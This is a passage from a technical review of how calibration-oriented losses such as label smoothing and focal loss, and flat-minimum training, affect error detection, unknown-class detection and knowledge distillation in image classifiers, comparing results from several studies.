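Suppose an input is a single number and the two known classes are equally common, centred on −2 and +2 with variance 1. An input of 0 lies halfway between them, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, and both rules may reject it. An input of 10 is far from both classes and probably belongs to neither, but it is so much closer to the second that the probability of that class is practically 1, and a rule based on softmax confidence would accept it. A score that rejects this input has to measure how unusual it is, which has little to do with whether an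 ordinary input is hard to classify.

So one can't infer how a loss will do on errors from how it does on unknown classes, or the reverse. Focal loss came out ahead in Mukhoti and colleagues' test with house numbers and slightly behind in Zhu and colleagues' test with errors, and both results can be right. Label smoothing did badly in nearly all the tests of either kind.

### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the loss function. They noticed that the AUROC for detecting errors peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy still rises. Stopping at the peak would lower the final accuracy, so they instead looked for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the loss.

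One study combined two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points late in training. Each technique improved the ranking in most of the study's tests, and the combination usually did best.

For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 90.8% to 93.8% and cut ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 85.0% to 87.2% and ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 15 corruptions and five severities, the combination raised the AUROC from cross-entropy's 79.5% to 84.7%, and the other three kinds of network gained 3 to 4 points. The 2022 study reports ranking measures but no ECE for the corrupted images. On clean images, at least, a method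 can improve both calibration and ranking when it improves the network instead of only lowering its confidence.

The flat-minimum methods improve error detection, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests focal loss mostly made it slightly worse. One would not expect this if focal loss worked mainly by flattening the loss surface, which is how Kimura and Naganuma conjecture that it improves calibration.

Training for flatter minima doesn't undo the effect of label smoothing either. When Xia and colleagues trained their vision transformer with sharpness-aware minimisation, it still accepted twice as many errors with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) as with cross-entropy.

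## Do these losses make worse teachers for distillation?

Large networks are often too slow or too expensive to run where people need them, for example on a portable scanner. In distillation, engineers train a smaller network (the student) to match the large network's (the teacher's) output probabilities on the training images. Training the teacher with a calibration loss changes the probabilities the student learns from.

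### What the wrong classes add

The one-hot label of a lorry photograph gives every class except "lorry" a probability of 0. A trained teacher gives some probability to "car" and almost none to "frog", because a lorry looks more like a car than a frog. The probability of "car" also varies between photographs, since some lorries look more like cars than others. These probabilities give the student information about similarities that the label leaves out.

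A very confident teacher passes on little information about which classes resemble each other. Suppose a ten-class teacher gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "lorry", 6 for "car" and 0 for the rest. The probabilities are 0.98 for lorry, 0.018 for car and 0.00004 for frog, and the last two barely affect the student's loss. The usual remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature. At *T* = 2 the three probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.006, so the resemblance to a car counts for more in the loss.

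The student's loss combines the true labels with the softened teacher:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,H(q,\,p) + \beta\,T^2\,H\bigl(p^t(T),\,p(T)\bigr)$$

Here *q* is the one-hot label, *p* is the student's output, and p^t(T) and p(T) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*. H is cross-entropy, and β sets the weight of the teacher. The factor *T*² compensates for the gradients, which shrink by a factor of about *T*² when the logits are divided by *T*. Temperature scaling divides the logits in the same way, but in distillation the division happens during training and *T* is chosen to make the student accurate.

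Label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability, so *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) describes distillation as an adaptive form of label smoothing. Unlike the uniform teacher, a useful teacher gives an incorrect class more probability if it resembles the correct one, and gives the incorrect classes more probability overall when the image is ambiguous.

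### A more accurate teacher with a worse student

Müller and colleagues noticed the problem while trying to repeat an earlier distillation result on MNIST. The teacher had two layers of 1,200 units, and the student had two layers of 800.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot labels and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.59% | 0.91% |

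The teacher trained with label smoothing was more accurate than the one trained with dropout, but its student was less accurate. This is weak evidence on its own, because the students differ by 17 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images and the teachers differed in both label smoothing and dropout.

In their better experiment, on CIFAR-10, they distilled a 56-layer teacher into AlexNet, a much older and less accurate kind of network, with five random seeds per setting and no true labels in the student's loss (β = 1). For teachers trained on one-hot labels, they varied the temperature from 1 to 16. For smoothed teachers, they fixed the temperature at 1 and varied ε from 0.15 to 0.75. They also trained students with label smoothing and no teacher, since distillation is only worthwhile if it beats that.

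Label smoothing made the teacher more accurate up to ε = 0.6. Every student of a teacher trained on one-hot labels beat the students trained directly with label smoothing, but the students of smoothed teachers did not, and some did worse.

Label smoothing makes a worse teacher because it pulls the examples of each class into a tight cluster in the last hidden layer. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a fully fitted teacher gives every lorry in the training set the same output, with 0.91 for lorry and 0.01 for every other class, including both car and frog. A student that learns from these outputs at *T* = 1 gets exactly the targets that ordinary label smoothing would give it, so the teacher adds nothing.

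Müller and colleagues checked this by estimating how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training images, drawn from two classes, produced it. The estimate would be ln 600 ≈ 6.4 if every image had its own recognisable value, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if the difference revealed only the class. It rose early in training and then fell towards 0.69, coming closer with label smoothing.

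### Smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, deny that smoothing generally harms distillation. They point out that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, and these classes are the hardest for a student model to separate. Information about how much a poodle resembles a fish matters less, because the two are easy to tell apart.

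They set *T* = 1 throughout and, except in the translation experiments, mostly trained students on the teacher's output alone. The table gives accuracy with a 50-layer teacher, first for the teacher trained on one-hot labels and then for the one trained on smoothed labels. About 30% of the training labels for the product photographs are wrong, and some species in the wildlife data have far more training images than others.

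| Data | Teacher | 18-layer student | 50-layer student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.1% / 76.1% | 71.4% / 71.8% | 76.3% / 77.1% |
| Bird species | 79.9% / 81.5% | 77.1% / 78.4% | 80.9% / 82.4% |
| Products, noisy labels | 66.2% / 66.8% | 65.3% / 65.4% | 67.4% / 67.5% |
| Wildlife, uneven classes | 73.7% / 72.9% | 67.8% / 67.2% | 74.1% / 72.8% |

Teachers trained with label smoothing produced students as good as or better than those of unsmoothed teachers, except on the wildlife data, where smoothing had also made the teacher worse. Their students were also as good or better on German-to-English translation. For a student whose weights and activations take just two values, the lead was only 0.1 points. With the true labels mixed back into the loss, the smoothed teacher's 18-layer ImageNet student stayed 0.15 to 0.26 points ahead.

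Shen and colleagues conclude that the teacher's accuracy matters most, regardless of how it is trained. The bird and wildlife rows fit that conclusion, but the ImageNet row doesn't, because the two teachers were equally accurate and the students still differed by 0.4 and 0.7 points.

I suspect much of the ImageNet gain is label smoothing passed on to the student. Shen and colleagues also trained a 50-layer network directly on smoothed labels, and it reached 77.1% accuracy after 160 epochs. The 50-layer student of the smoothed teacher reached the same accuracy after 200 epochs. If so, the teacher added little beyond what smoothed labels would have provided, which is what Müller and colleagues had found. The same comparison isn't possible for the 18-layer student, because there is no 18-layer network trained directly on smoothed labels for a comparably long time.

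### Raising the temperature

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to settle the dispute by varying the temperature. For images, they used a 50-layer teacher trained with label smoothing of ε = 0.1 or with none, and for translation they used a Transformer. They trained the students on the teacher's output alone. Each cell gives the result with the one-hot teacher, then with the smoothed one. The last row gives BLEU scores and the others give accuracies, mostly averaged over three runs.

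| Data and student | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 | 66.2 / 65.5 |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 | 74.3 / 74.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 68.9 / 69.9 | | 68.5 / 58.2 | |
| Birds, 18 layers | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 | 73.6 / 67.2 |
| Birds, 50 layers | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 | 79.8 / 77.2 |
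| Birds, MobileNet-V2 | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 | 75.4 / 70.4 |
| English to German | 24.9 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 23.4 | 22.0 / 22.1 | 6.6 / 6.5 |

(Their appendix gives somewhat different figures for the 18-layer ImageNet student of the smoothed teacher, such as 67.7% instead of 66.6% at *T* = 3. The direction is the same.)

At *T* = 1, the smoothed teacher's student did better in every row. As the temperature rose, students of smoothed teachers got worse, especially small students. EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, lost almost 12 points between *T* = 1 and *T* = 3. But in translation, the students of both teachers got worse at the same rate, and the 50-layer ImageNet student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at *T* = 3.

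Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain the harm by what they call systematic diffusion. A teacher trained with label smoothing keeps some information about which classes are similar. For pictures of standard poodles, their smoothed teacher's second most probable class was the miniature poodle, at least 100 times as probable as 976 of the other classes. A higher temperature raises that second probability relative to the first, so the student learns to place the two poodles closer together. This undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues counted as the benefit of smoothing. Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured the distances between class centres in the student's last hidden layer for ten classes of dogs and snakes. On the training images, raising the temperature from *T* = 1 to *T* = 3 moved all ten closer to similar classes, relative to dissimilar ones.

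Most of the damage has a simpler explanation. A smoothed teacher gives every wrong class a small minimum probability, and a temperature above 1 raises all of these minimums. On the bird data, which has 200 classes, a fully fitted teacher with ε = 0.1 gives the true class 0.90 at *T* = 1 but only 0.18 at *T* = 2 and 0.06 at *T* = 3. The student then learns from a nearly uniform distribution.

The teachers' measured entropies agree with this. The maximum for 200 classes is 5.30.

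| Temperature | One-hot teacher, measured | Smoothed teacher, measured | Fully fitted smoothed teacher, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.55 | 4.83 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 5.12 | 5.21 |

Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that smoothness alone can't explain their results, and they tested this by matching the average entropy of the teachers' outputs, using *T* = 5.6 for the one-hot teacher and *T* = 3 for the smoothed one. The smoothed teacher's students were still worse, by 0.5 points with 18 layers and 0.4 with MobileNet-V2, which they take as evidence for diffusion. But when both teachers used *T* = 3, the gaps were 2.6 and 2.3 points, so matching the entropy removed about four-fifths of the harm. The remaining gaps are about the size of the larger differences between runs.

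Their advice to use a smoothed teacher only at *T* = 1 is sound in either case. Comparing the teachers at their own best temperatures is fairer than fixing one temperature for both. On that comparison, the smoothed teacher does better in eight of their nine basic pairings of data and student and the one-hot teacher in the other, though five of the eight leads are a quarter of a point or less.

However, temperature doesn't fully explain why the studies disagree. Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute Müller and colleagues' negative result to high temperatures. This fits the MNIST experiment, where the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. But on CIFAR-10, distillation from the smoothed teachers used *T* = 1 and still didn't help. Neither of the later studies used CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

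Two differences could account for this. The CIFAR-10 teachers used stronger smoothing, with ε of at least 0.15, and they had fitted their training images almost perfectly. A teacher that makes mistakes on its training set, as ImageNet networks usually do, has not packed every class into a tight cluster, so its outputs contain more information that a student can learn from. Müller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which teacher would do better in translation, where their network predicted only about 80% of the training words correctly.

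### Does a better calibrated teacher help?

Even if label smoothing hurts students by erasing similarities, its effect on calibration might still help them. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) distilled 17 pretrained CIFAR-100 teachers into two small students and compared each student's accuracy with its teacher's accuracy and calibration error. The error measure resembles ECE but covers the probabilities of all classes and puts equally many images in each bin. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

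| Student | Teacher's calibration error | Teacher's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small wide network | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

They explain the link by splitting an overconfident teacher's output into a calibrated part and an excess that sits on the true class, p^t = (1 − *k*)p_cal + *kq*. At *T* = 1 the distillation loss then becomes, up to a constant,

$$L = (1-\beta+\beta k)\,H(q,p) + \beta(1-k)\,H(p_{cal},p)$$

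So overconfidence works like a smaller β. With β = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5, the student gives the informative part of the teacher's output a weight of only 0.45.

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues softened the teachers with temperature scaling. Across six pairings of related networks, student accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points with standard distillation and by 0.2 to 0.5 points with a more elaborate method. Accuracy rose in every case, though some gains were small compared with the spread between runs, which was up to 0.4 points. An earlier study, *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (2021), also found that scaling CIFAR-10 teachers made most students more accurate.

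Neither study separates the effect of better calibration from the effect of softer targets. Making an overconfident teacher better calibrated also softens its targets, and Kim and colleagues list this smoothing as one reason for the gain. The student also learns from the training images. If the teacher classifies all of them correctly, it is calibrated on them only when its confidence is 1, and its output then adds nothing to the labels.

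*Dice Semimetric Losses* (2023), a paper on image segmentation, shows that a teacher's calibration error sets an upper limit on the bias that its targets introduce into the student's loss. It suggests that smoothed teachers hurt students because people distil them at temperatures that suit overconfident teachers, and that a lower temperature would keep their calibration error small. This agrees with the good results at *T* = 1 but doesn't explain those on CIFAR-10, because a calibrated teacher can still be uninformative, and a low bias would not bring back the missing similarities.

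*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) requires both properties. It corrects the teacher's output to keep its entropy within limits suited to the image, give classes related to the true one a minimum share of the probability, and cap the share of clearly incompatible classes. For the lorry, "car" would keep a share and "frog" would get almost nothing. Label smoothing raises the entropy but treats "car" and "frog" alike. Distilling at a moderate temperature from a teacher trained on one-hot labels also raises the entropy, but keeps "car" more probable than "frog".

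A search found no experiment with a teacher trained on focal loss or with an MMCE penalty, although one may exist. Focal loss slows the growth of confidence without pushing the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, so one can guess that a focal-loss teacher should behave like a one-hot teacher with a temperature already built in, and work best at a lower distillation temperature. MMCE has little effect once a network has fitted its training images, so teachers trained with it probably differ little from ordinary ones.

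### What the student inherits

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that distillation passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration. In experiments with language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were calibrated against the real data, but students trained only on its top answer were not. For example, if the next word is "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, a good teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. A student that copies the full output also learns 0.6, but one that sees only the top answer always sees "cat" and learns a probability of 1.

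The ability to recognise unknown classes does seem to pass from teacher to student. Lee and Cheon distilled their unsmoothed networks into students of the same design, and the students' AUROCs were close to their teachers'. They then applied outlier exposure to the CIFAR-10 teachers and distilled them into students that saw only CIFAR-10 images and the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for a teacher that had trained on unrelated images from Tiny-ImageNet.

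| Unknown images | Teacher | Student, same design | Student, DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 84.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| House numbers | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The DenseNet student had half as many weights as the teacher and a different design, so the effect doesn't depend on copying the architecture. On handwritten digits, both students' AUROC was well above their teacher's. Distillation also recovered the accuracy lost to outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.6% in the original network to 75.6% in the teacher, then rose to 76.8% in the student. The student's ECE was 10.6%, lower than the teacher's 14.8% and the original network's 12.1%.

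Label smoothing mostly lowers the AUROC for detecting unknown classes, so one would expect students of smoothed teachers to be worse at detecting them too. Lee and Cheon connect the two theoretically, but they did not distill a smoothed teacher.

There is even less evidence under dataset shift. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, 2023) combined distillation with data augmentations that cut out or blend parts of images, and reported calibrated students with no loss of accuracy. The tests included four kinds of corruption from CIFAR-100-C, but the teachers had no calibration training, so the results can't show whether training the teacher with a calibration loss helps or harms the student on corrupted images. A search found no test of a distilled student's calibration on out-of-domain data.
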